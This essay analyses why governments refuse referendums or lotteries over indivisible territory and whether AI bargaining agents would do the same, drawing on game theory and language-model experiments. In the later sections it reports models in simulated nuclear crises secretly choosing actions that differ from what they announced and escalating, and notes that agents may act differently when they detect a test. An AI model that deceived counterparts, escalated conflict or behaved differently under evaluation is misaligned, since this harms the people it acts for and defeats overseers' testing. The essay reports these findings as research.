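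Refusing a referendum can be risky, because the region may hold one anyway. In Germann's data, the risk of a new separatist war rose by about 11 percentage points after a vote held without the government's agreement and fell by about 2 after one both sides had agreed to. Part of this difference probably existed before the votes, since two sides that can agree on a referendum are already less likely to fight. Germann compared each dispute with itself at other times, but acknowledges this doesn't fully solve the problem.

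He also notes that governments with few potential challengers may be more accommodating, as Walter's theory predicts, but that states are generally unwilling to give up territory. Sanjaume Calvet, Harguindéguy and Sánchez Sánchez (2024), in *Self-determination vs. state sovereignty*, tested Walter's prediction on 70 independence referendums held in liberal democracies between 1945 and 2022. They counted a government as agreeing if it did not try to stop the vote by law or by force. By this standard, governments agreed to 58 of the 70. The number of separatist movements in a country made no detectable difference to whether its government agreed.

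Political incentives mattered much more. Sanjaume Calvet and colleagues adapted a formula by the political scientist Matt Qvortrup, in which the chance of a referendum rises with the competition a politician faces and falls with the square of the distance between the politician's position and the median voter's, so doubling the distance cuts the chance to a quarter. They simplified this to a score from 0 to 2, with one point if a government faced pressure to agree and one if it could expect a result that suited it. Each point raised the probability of agreement by about 40 percentage points. Each additional 1 per cent of the country's population living in the region lowered it by about 2 percentage points.

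The study has several weaknesses as a test of reputation. France, the United States and Britain account for about 50 of the 70 votes, and most of the territories were small and remote, many of them islands. Sanjaume Calvet and colleagues acknowledge that letting such places go sets less of a precedent than losing part of the mainland. Someone who knows which governments agreed may also see incentives more readily in those cases.

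The study also includes only referendums that took place. If a government refuses one and the region gives up, the refusal isn't recorded. A country where fear of precedent had blocked every referendum would be missing from the data.

### Scotland and Catalonia

The UK agreed to honour the result of Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, while Spain tried to stop Catalonia's in 2017. Both governments had other regions that might try to leave. Spain had the Basque Country, and the UK had Wales and Northern Ireland, the latter of which already had a legal route to a vote on joining Ireland. The number of potential challengers alone therefore doesn't explain why the two governments acted differently, though the Basque movement was arguably a more serious threat than the Welsh one.

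Sanjaume Calvet and colleagues give Spain a score of 0 for Catalonia and say the British government had both incentives to agree. They estimate that this difference alone accounts for about 80 percentage points. Catalonia also has about 16 per cent of Spain's population, while Scotland has 8 per cent of Britain's, and this adds roughly another 16 points. Spain, unlike Britain, would also have needed to change its constitution. But a ban on secession may itself reflect a fear of setting precedents, so it doesn't rule out reputation as a motive.

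Britain's behaviour since 2014 allows a better comparison, because it still has the same regions. When the British government agreed to the referendum in 2012, polls put support for independence at about a third, and the separatists lost by 55 per cent to 45. In May 2026 the Scottish Parliament voted 72 to 55 to ask for the power to hold another. The British government refused at once, as Bussey and Keenan report in *MSPs back John Swinney's independence motion but Westminster rejects referendum*. Its spokesperson said there was no longer wide agreement on holding a vote, as there had been before 2014.

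The odds had also become much worse for the government. A poll earlier in the year, which The Week cites in *Scottish independence*, found 47 per cent for independence and 44 per cent against. Suppose the resentment and lost seats from refusing a vote would harm the government a fifth as much as losing Scotland. It should then agree to a vote if its chance of losing is one in ten and refuse if it is one in two, even if Britain had no other restless region.

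Precedent could still have mattered, because demands from other regions may have become more serious. Andy Burnham, who had since become prime minister, called referendums "off the table" in Northern Ireland and "off limits" in Scotland, according to the Scottish National Party's *Westminster decides democracy is "off limits"* (2026). A government worried about precedent would want to refuse both, but so would one that didn't want to risk losing either.

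### Quebec and Alberta

Canada allowed Quebec to vote on sovereignty in 1980 and 1995, although the federal government never formally consented. The separatists lost the second vote by about one percentage point. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada held that no province could leave unilaterally, but that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate. Qvortrup (2017) sees this as a pragmatic ruling by judges who understood that legality depends on some degree of legitimacy.

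The ruling gave every province a possible way to leave Canada, which a government afraid of setting precedents should want to avoid. On 19 October 2026 Alberta became the second province to hold a vote related to separation. Voters chose between staying in Canada and beginning the process needed for a binding referendum. NetNewsLedger's *Alberta Referendum Results* (2026) gives an unofficial count of about 76 per cent for staying and 24 per cent for beginning the process.

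Canada's tolerance of Quebec's 1995 referendum gave Alberta's separatists a procedure to follow, but it probably did not cause the grievances behind Alberta's vote, which came 31 years later. A former premier quoted in *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (KJZZ, 2026) said that separatist parties there had traditionally won only 1 or 2 per cent of the vote. He thought that anger over Covid restrictions had mobilised activists who later joined the movement. Many Albertans also resented federal oil policy.

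Two weeks before the Alberta vote, the separatist Parti Québécois won Quebec's election without a majority. It has promised a third referendum after Donald Trump leaves office in 2029, and the Liberal and Conservative leaders in Quebec have promised to try to stop it, as Narcity reports in *Five takeaways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government*. Only about 30 per cent of Quebecers support independence, according to a political scientist quoted in Daily Sabah's *Separatists win in French-speaking Quebec, eye Canada exit*, so Canada's government can be relaxed about a referendum. Its response to one it expected to lose would be much better evidence of how much it fears setting a precedent.

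### Votes that end wars

A vote that ends a war is closer to the lottery in Powell's proof than a referendum in Scotland, Quebec or Alberta, where a government that refuses a vote isn't choosing war. In a 2025 study, Kentaro Fujikawa examined why governments agree to such votes after long wars. The study covers Western Sahara, Eritrea, East Timor, Bougainville and South Sudan, and India's World summarises it in *Ultimate Concessions?*.

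Indonesia and Sudan both had many other discontented groups when they agreed to referendums. Indonesia allowed East Timor to vote in 1999, although Walter argues that it had fought there to deter other minorities. Sudan promised the south a referendum in the 2005 peace agreement, while it was fighting another rebellion in Darfur. So having many potential challengers didn't make agreement impossible. But Indonesia had occupied East Timor for almost 24 years before the vote, and Sudan's second north–south war had lasted about 22 years before the peace agreement. Fear of precedent may have delayed both votes, though a government that only wanted to keep the territory would also have held out as long as it could.

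### Taking a territorial dispute to judges

A state with several territorial disputes has the same reason to avoid courts as a government with several restless regions has to avoid referendums. Malaysia nevertheless let the International Court of Justice decide two of its disputes, and it accepted both rulings. It won the small islands of Ligitan and Sipadan from Indonesia in 2002 and lost the island of Pedra Branca to Singapore in 2008.

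But Malaysia has refused to let the court decide the Philippine claim to Sabah, a Malaysian state with several million people. Malaysia's other disputes don't explain this refusal, because it also had them when it agreed to go to court over the islands. A simpler explanation is that it could lose more this time, since it already holds Sabah, which is to Malaysia roughly what Scotland is to Britain.

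Indonesia's part in the first case is also surprising for a government supposedly worried about precedent. It agreed in 1997 to go to court over the islands, while it was still fighting to keep East Timor and Aceh, and it accepted its defeat in 2002. Perhaps it thought its own regions would learn nothing from a dispute with a foreign state over two tiny islands. That would fit the earlier evidence that reputations carry over only between similar disputes.

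Several states dispute China's claims in the South China Sea. China refused to take part when the Philippines began arbitration in 2013, and it rejected the 2016 ruling. Concern about the other claimants would explain this, but China has generally preferred direct talks, and it made concessions in most of its land disputes without going to court. It also had the stronger navy, so it had little to gain from risking its position in arbitration.

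These illustrative cases do not show whether states with several disputes refuse judges more often than states with one. A proper test would have to cover all territorial disputes, including those that no state offered to submit to a judge, and control for the value of the land and the strength of each side's legal case. Otherwise, a large state with many neighbours might seem to refuse because it cares about precedent when it is relying on its army.

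### Parties with nobody left to deter

If reputation were the main obstacle to lotteries, parties with no further challengers should accept them, provided somebody could enforce the result. The government of Cyprus is close to being in that position. Since 1974 the island's territorial dispute has been between the Greek and Turkish communities, and no third community is waiting to make a similar claim. Yet the government opposed the Turkish Cypriots' attempts to form their own state, and in decades of talks nobody has seriously proposed drawing lots.

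Czechoslovakia had no third republic to deter either, but its leaders negotiated the 1993 separation without a referendum. Having no other challengers may have made it easier to let Slovakia go, but it didn't make anyone want to decide the outcome by lottery.

Two countries are too few to prove much. Cyprus also has Turkish troops on the island and no neutral power that both sides trust to enforce the result of a lottery, so the commitment problem alone could explain its case.

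Separatists' behaviour is more revealing, because a region usually makes one demand of one government and so has no reputation to protect. Even a region too weak to fight would gain from a lottery, but separatists ask for referendums, autonomy or independence instead.

Some regions do care about their reputation, as the Chechens may have done, and a new state may contain minorities with claims of their own. In 2026 an Alberta court blocked a separatist petition because nobody had properly consulted First Nations about its effect on their treaty rights, according to Geo News' *Canada's oil-rich Alberta rejects independence bid as voters deliver major blow* (2026). Separatists may see no point in proposing a lottery that the government would refuse, though they often demand referendums that governments are certain to refuse, because the refusal itself can win them sympathy. Most probably don't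 want a lottery, perhaps because they believe that their people have a right to decide, which a draw would ignore.

The laboratory evidence is more favourable to the reputational explanation. In Kimbrough and colleagues' experiment, where no later challengers were watching, nearly evenly matched pairs usually settled by a binding coin toss. But they were playing for money, and the experiment had no version with onlookers, so it can't show how much their absence contributed.

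Outside the laboratory, governments with one potential challenger seem to avoid lotteries about as consistently as governments with twenty, so concern for reputation can't be necessary for refusal. It could still be enough on its own in a country like India, where a government might refuse a lottery even if a trusted outsider guaranteed the result. But if nearly every government would refuse anyway, we can't learn from comparing refusals of lotteries how often reputation would have been enough.

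Referendums allow a better comparison because governments accept some and refuse others. The chance of losing and the value of the region explain these decisions better than the number of other claimants does. Even without the fear of later challenges, a government would probably agree to a lottery only if it trusted the enforcer, accepted the odds and was willing to let chance decide.

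## Would AI agents have the same reason to refuse a lottery?

Companies and individuals have begun to do some of their bargaining through AI agents, which are programs that can negotiate and act on their behalf. Two agents may bargain over something that can't be divided, such as an exclusive contract or first place in a queue. A lottery could spare their owners a lawsuit or a long stand-off. The agent that holds the disputed item might still refuse, as a government might, to discourage future claimants.

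### Lotteries in research on AI conflict

Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have discussed lotteries mainly as a way to settle a dispute between two parties. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, restates Powell's proof with a computer in place of the urn. Two countries that both trust a simulation of their war could let one run of it decide who gets the territory. Because such draws are possible, Clifton thinks private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments are more plausible causes of conflict than indivisible stakes.

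A trusted simulator could also settle a disagreement about the odds, which an urn can't do. But Clifton points out that the parties may disagree about which estimates to trust, and would then have to bargain over that too.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of a holy site that two countries claim. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's.) As in Powell's argument, the loser of a lottery may not honour the result. Clifton lists indivisibility as a cause of conflict only where the parties can't randomise.

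Reputation plays a small part in this work. The 2020 agenda notes that agents can make threats credible by repeatedly carrying them out, but not in its discussion of the simulated war. The later essay asks why rational agents would fight if they all preferred another outcome. A defender with many challengers may not face that puzzle, because it may prefer fighting to a lottery.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists commitment problems among several sources of risk when many AI systems interact. These problems again concern whether agents can keep agreements, but a defender worried about its reputation might refuse even an agreement that everyone would keep.

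### Which conditions carry over

The reputation argument needs many challengers, a record they can see, doubt about the defender's type and a long enough future.

AI agents could easily meet the first condition. An agent that handles a company's licences might deal with thousands of counterparts a year, and some could make a claim with a single message. Few governments face challenges this easy to make.

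The second condition is less certain. Other regions usually hear about a war, but two agents can settle in private. Unless a marketplace publishes the result or the counterpart passes it on, a concession can't damage anyone's reputation. Even a published record has no effect if the next challenger never receives it. Many agents run on language models, which have no record of earlier conversations unless their operators supply one.

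How much the future matters to an agent depends on how often challenges come and how soon its owner replaces it. In the earlier chain-store example, a weak defender gained by refusing lotteries only if it valued each encounter at more than 0.8 of the one before. Suppose an agent receives a challenge every day, and its owner has a 1 per cent chance each day of switching to a model with an unrelated policy. Ignoring any other discounting, the agent values each encounter at 0.99 of the one before, so it can gain by refusing. If challenges come once a month and the owner has a one-in-four chance of switching each month, the figure is 0.75, and a weak agent would not gain by refusing.

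This assumes that a reputation belongs to the model and disappears with it. If challengers associate the reputation with the owner instead, it could outlast many models, as a state's reputation seems to outlast its leaders.

Opponents can doubt an agent's type only if some agents really would rather fight than concede. An owner could instruct an agent to behave that way, but training could also produce such agents by accident. Clifton's essay describes "conflict-prone preferences", such as spite or a willingness to go on punishing an opponent that refuses the agent's terms. Rewarding an agent in training for beating its opponents, instead of for its own score, could favour these preferences, because the agent then gains by giving something up if its rival loses more.

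Clifton thinks the extreme forms are unlikely. But in Kreps and Wilson's model, even a small chance that a defender is genuinely tough can deter early challengers. Accidents of training could therefore produce such defenders, whose origin the economic models leave vague.

### One concession by thousands of copies

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and copies with the same instructions are likely to behave in much the same way when they face the same situation. So when one copy has just conceded, a challenger facing another can predict its response with much less guesswork than a region needs to predict whether its government would treat it like the region next door.

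The closest formal analogy is in *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), a theoretical paper on bargaining that isn't about AI. In its model, one party, C, bargains with A and B at the same time, and any of the three may be a type that never gives way. If C concedes to A, B learns that C isn't that type. B might still be that type, so C can no longer gain by holding out and concedes to B at once. C therefore has to treat the two negotiations as a single decision. Copies of an AI model may be in C's position, but with thousands of negotiations instead of two.

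The damage depends on how similar challengers think the copies are. Suppose they challenge whenever they put the chance of a fight below one half. They think there is a 60 per cent chance that a model is tough, so they leave its copies alone. Then one copy concedes:

- If every copy has the same policy, the estimate drops to zero for all of them.
- If another customer has probably given its copy different instructions, the concession matters less. Let x be the chance that the two policies are unrelated. The estimate for the second copy is then 0.6x, which stays above one half only if x is more than 83 per cent.

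Agreeing to a lottery doesn't necessarily lower challengers' estimate of an AI agent's resolve, because tough and weak agents may both accept good odds. But it would show challengers everywhere that copies of the same model accept lotteries.

A shared reputation creates a conflict between a developer and its customers. A customer with a single dispute gains from a lottery, but agreeing to one may lead to more claims against other customers. The developer loses business if its model becomes known as an easy target, so it might train the model to refuse lotteries even when a customer wants one. It could instead let customers set their own policies. One customer's concession would then reveal less about whether others would concede, but one customer's decision to fight would also reveal less about whether others would fight, so copies of the model would protect each other less.

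### Learning a policy without watching a fight

In the chain-store models, challengers learn about a defender by watching it deal with others. Dilmé and Kolb added outside signals of the defender's type. A challenger that can use the same AI model as the defender can learn much more by testing the model on hundreds of invented disputes before making a real claim.

Private tests make bluffing harder. An agent that would fight nine challenges in ten has a 35 per cent chance of fighting in all of ten independent tests, but only a 4 per cent chance of fighting in all of thirty. Enough private tests would remove most of the doubt that a weak defender relies on in Kreps and Wilson's model.

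Once challengers know an agent's policy, they learn nothing new about its resolve when it agrees to a lottery. The reputational reason to refuse therefore disappears, as it does under Powell's assumption of complete information. The other reason to refuse gets stronger, because challengers can find out that the agent accepts lotteries even before it has accepted one.

Transparency makes a policy of always fighting just as easy to discover, and the agent might never have to fight. In the earlier example, a weak defender got 2 from each challenger that stayed quiet and 1.4 on average from a lottery. An owner who can commit the agent to a policy before anyone tests it should therefore choose always to fight rather than accept a lottery, provided this deters nearly everyone.

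A tester with the right model may still not know the owner's private instructions or the agent's records and budget. The model may also behave differently if something in the test shows that the dispute isn't real. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), a challenger can study those, but working out a policy from them is much harder than watching what the model does.

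A defender may have good reason to hide parts of itself. In Clifton's essay, an agent has a military strength θ, which gives it a chance p(θ) of winning a war, and a secret technology v that an opponent could use against it. If the agent can't reveal one without the other, it may reveal neither, and then the two sides can't agree on fair odds. Clifton suggests that the agent reveal both only in return for the opponent's binding promise not to misuse v. The parties then settle by a costless lottery that the agent wins with probability p(θ).

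This is a matched lottery that also solves the problem of private information. Clifton also suggests that agents could have copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the agents need to reach a deal. He warns that it may be impossible to check some disclosures or to summarise what makes a complex agent willing to fight. These ideas also concern only the parties to the dispute, so onlookers would still learn that the defender accepts lotteries unless the promise covered secrecy too.

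### Replacing a costly display with a commitment

An AI agent might prove that it would fight without the waste of an actual fight, by letting others inspect a program that it can't change. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by submitting something else.

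The same device could support a lottery. Each agent could run a program that accepts the draw and honours the result if the other program is identical, but fights otherwise. This would remove the loser's temptation to fight, as long as the program controlled what happened to the stake.

An AI agent's code often can't guarantee that the agent will honor a lottery's result. In Clifton's example, two robots choose a move by pressing a button, and a robot's code may call for one move while the robot makes another. An owner might likewise switch off an agent that had lost a lottery. The problem is easier to solve when software can transfer the stake, which it can do with money in a locked account but not with a province.

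*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) cites a paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld on commitments that others can check afterwards. Such commitments would suit lotteries, because everyone can see whether the loser gave up the stake.

An agent that could prove it would fight wouldn't need to build a reputation by fighting. But the proof would have to be extremely reliable. In Adolph and Wolfstetter's model, even a small chance of misreading a commitment destroyed its deterrent value.

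Reliable commitments also have dangers. Clifton's 2020 agenda compares them to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. There, both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Committing to drive straight is better than swerving whenever the chance that the other driver has also committed is below one in ten.

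Suppose a defender's owner commits its agent to refusing every lottery, while a challenger's owner commits its agent to fighting unless it gets one, each expecting the other to stay flexible. Both commitments are credible, so the agents fight, though neither owner wanted that. Clifton calls the rush to commit first a "commitment race". He also warns that better ways of making credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats.

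Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed limiting the harm with what they call a safe Pareto improvement. The parties let their agents bargain as they otherwise would, but arrange in advance to replace bad outcomes with ones that are no worse for anybody. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines the idea for programs that can read each other's code. A change counts as a safe Pareto improvement only if it leaves every player at least as well off, whatever programs they started with. One way to achieve this is "renegotiation", in which the programs first compute what they would have done and, if the result is wasteful, switch to something better for both.

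A lottery could be the replacement for a fight, but the odds would matter. Suppose the stake is worth 100, the challenger would win a fight 30 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 20:

| | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 10 | 50 |
| Matched lottery (30% chance for the challenger) | 30 | 70 |
| Lottery with a 10% chance for the challenger | 10 | 90 |

The matched lottery makes challenging more attractive, because the challenger gets 30 instead of the 10 it would get from a fight. With a 10 per cent chance in the lottery, the challenger gets the same 10, so challenging is no more attractive than before. An 11 per cent chance would give it a small reason to accept the lottery.

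This could remove much of the reputational objection. The draw would replace a fight only if the defender's original program would have fought, so onlookers who could verify this would learn the same thing as from a real fight. They would also see that the draw still gave the challenger almost nothing more than a fight would.

However, owners choose those original programs. A safe Pareto improvement protects the parties from the consequences of given programs, but doesn't by itself stop them from choosing more aggressive ones. If fights never really happen, a weak owner can safely choose a program that always fights, and a challenger can choose one that always makes extreme demands. Onlookers would then learn little about the defender's resolve, although a binding program could still deter them.

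Clifton discusses a related proposal called surrogate goals. An agent adopts an extra goal that doesn't really matter to its owner, so that opponents threaten that goal instead of something valuable. He requires that the new goal attract at most slightly more threats than before. A lottery for AI agents needs the same safeguard.

### False identities

A challenger can also multiply its claims by using several names. A region needs land and people, but an AI agent may be able to open another account for free. If a defender offers each claimant a separate draw with a 10 per cent chance of winning the same stake, a challenger using ten names has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of winning it.

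The defender could instead hold one draw in which all claimants share a fixed 10 per cent chance. The table compares the two methods, and the second case also includes one honest claimant with a single name.

| Names the cheat uses | Cheat's chance with separate draws | Cheat's chance in a shared draw | Honest claimant's chance in the shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
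| 5 | 41% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

A shared draw protects the defender, whose chance of keeping the stake remains 90 per cent, but it hurts the honest claimant. It also works only if all the claims arrive together. If a cheat returned next month under a new name, the defender would have to refuse or hold another draw.

Entry fees don't solve this problem well. If the stake is worth 100, each separate draw is worth 10 to anyone who hasn't yet won, so a cheat will keep paying any fee below 10. A higher fee would stop the cheat but also keep out an honest claimant who wanted only one draw. The defender therefore has to check who is behind each name, perhaps by dealing only with agents whose owners have proved their identity.

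False names can also undermine reputations. A defender that has conceded could return under a new name with a clean record, which would make conceding less damaging. Challengers would then have reason to distrust every newcomer. A challenger could use one name to test a defender and another to make its real claim. A defender that mistook one challenger with ten names for ten challengers might refuse a lottery it would do better to accept.

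### Simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with language models provide some evidence about how such agents behave. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

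The models had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, including a purely symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The most accommodating action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

The models also wrote about reputation when explaining their decisions. In one game against itself, Claude escalated sharply after writing that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". To explain the lack of concessions, Payne suggests that training may have made it easier for models to learn escalation than surrender, or that their reasoning may treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

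Payne told the models in several prompts that backing down would invite further challenges. In the scenario where Claude wrote about rivals worldwide, the prompt included a warning to the declining power that backing down would trigger "a cascade of challenges globally". Claude's remark partly repeated the prompt, so it doesn't show that a model would reach this conclusion on its own.

The rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A concession could reduce losses from fighting, but it usually meant losing territory, and the opponent didn't have to offer anything in return. Refusing to concede was therefore often sensible even without an audience.

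Each game also had only two players and no real audience. The rivals and allies who were supposedly watching existed only in the prompts, so none of them could make a demand later. The 30 actions Payne let the models choose from didn't include a lottery, so the models never had to choose between drawing lots and fighting.

The games show how a visible record can mislead. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. Its opponents often rated it highly credible, but they had learned to expect restraint, which made it safer to attack. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000.

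Some opponents relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before it attacked. A challenger that had tested it only in disputes without deadlines could have made the same mistake. This fits the theory's condition that a reputation carries over only to similar situations. But Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

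Threats and attacks didn't deter opponents very well. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of actions at the nuclear level, which included merely announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and after 18 per cent of actions at or above the level of actual nuclear use. But these figures cover only how an opponent responded within the same crisis, whereas a government that refuses a lottery hopes to influence others who haven't yet made a claim.

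### Games with a record of past moves

Akata, Schulz and colleagues ran a simpler set of experiments in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). They had older models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, play ten-round games with two options per player. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if they betrayed each other. If only one cooperated, it got nothing and the other got 10.

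GPT-4 played against a simple program that betrayed it in the first round and cooperated in every later one. GPT-4 never cooperated again. It scored 90 points, compared with 72 if it had kept cooperating, but the program got only 10, so together they earned 100 points instead of a possible 154.

GPT-4 had no later opponent to impress, although its behavior resembled that of an agent protecting a reputation for resolve. It could also gain by betraying a program that would never retaliate. When Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again. Much of its apparent toughness may have depended on how it interpreted the other player's first move.

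Another of their games is closer to a dispute over something indivisible. The players had to choose the same option to earn anything, but each preferred a different one. People often solve such games by taking turns. When GPT-4's partner alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, and the two matched only half the time. The result matters here because Fearon mentioned alternation, together with random allocation, as a way to settle indivisible disputes. But GPT-4's behaviour was a failure to coordinate, and it never had the option of a binding draw.

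*CoopEval* (2026) compared ways to sustain cooperation between language models and found that visible reputations worked significantly less well than repeated play. Models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. When explaining their choices, they often mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended.

A reputation for resolve deters challengers only if they draw the right conclusion from it. If AI challengers can't do this reliably, a defender gains less by fighting and loses less by conceding. Contracts worked better than reputation in *CoopEval*, where a single well-designed proposal was often enough to get all the models to cooperate. This suggests AI agents may find an enforceable agreement more useful than a good record.

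*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found a similar weakness in markets where sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. Repeated dealings did little to keep sellers honest, because buyers failed to punish dishonesty. Among sellers instructed to care about overall efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging but increased sales of unnecessary treatment.

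These experiments are about reputations for cooperation or honesty, which a concession can improve. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studied repeated negotiations between several models. When the models listed their criteria for trusting others, they gave the most weight to consistency and compromise. An agent that accepted a lottery might look more trustworthy to such models, even if it also looked easier to challenge.

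*SCARCE* (2026) studied coding agents that had to share limited slots. Some of them considered how other agents would later read their decisions, which *SCARCE* links to Kreps and Wilson's work on reputation. The agents also traded concessions for future favours, so thinking about the future could make them more willing to give way. They sometimes reopened an order they had already settled when new information arrived, so an AI agent may not accept a losing draw unless it is bound to do so.

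### How far to trust the experiments

The models in Akata and colleagues' study date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the ones in Payne's games too. GPT-4's refusal to forgive may be weak evidence about current agents. Payne's results are more recent, but 21 games are too few for precise estimates, and a deadline changed one model's behaviour almost completely.

Role-play is another problem, because Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War, and language models have learned from a great deal of writing about that period. Their warnings about credibility may reflect what leaders and strategists wrote rather than what an agent would do with its owner's money. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same prompts, so the historical setting can't have determined everything. That is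 a good answer for the differences between the models, but the setting could still explain why all three refused to concede.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent something indivisible and having a series of challengers claim it. The agent could concede, fight or accept a binding lottery, and the prompts wouldn't mention what later challengers might conclude from its choice. Researchers could vary whether later challengers saw the agent's record, how many were still to come, and whether they knew they faced copies of the same model. If agents refused the lottery just as often when no later challenger would see their record, reputation couldn't be the main reason.
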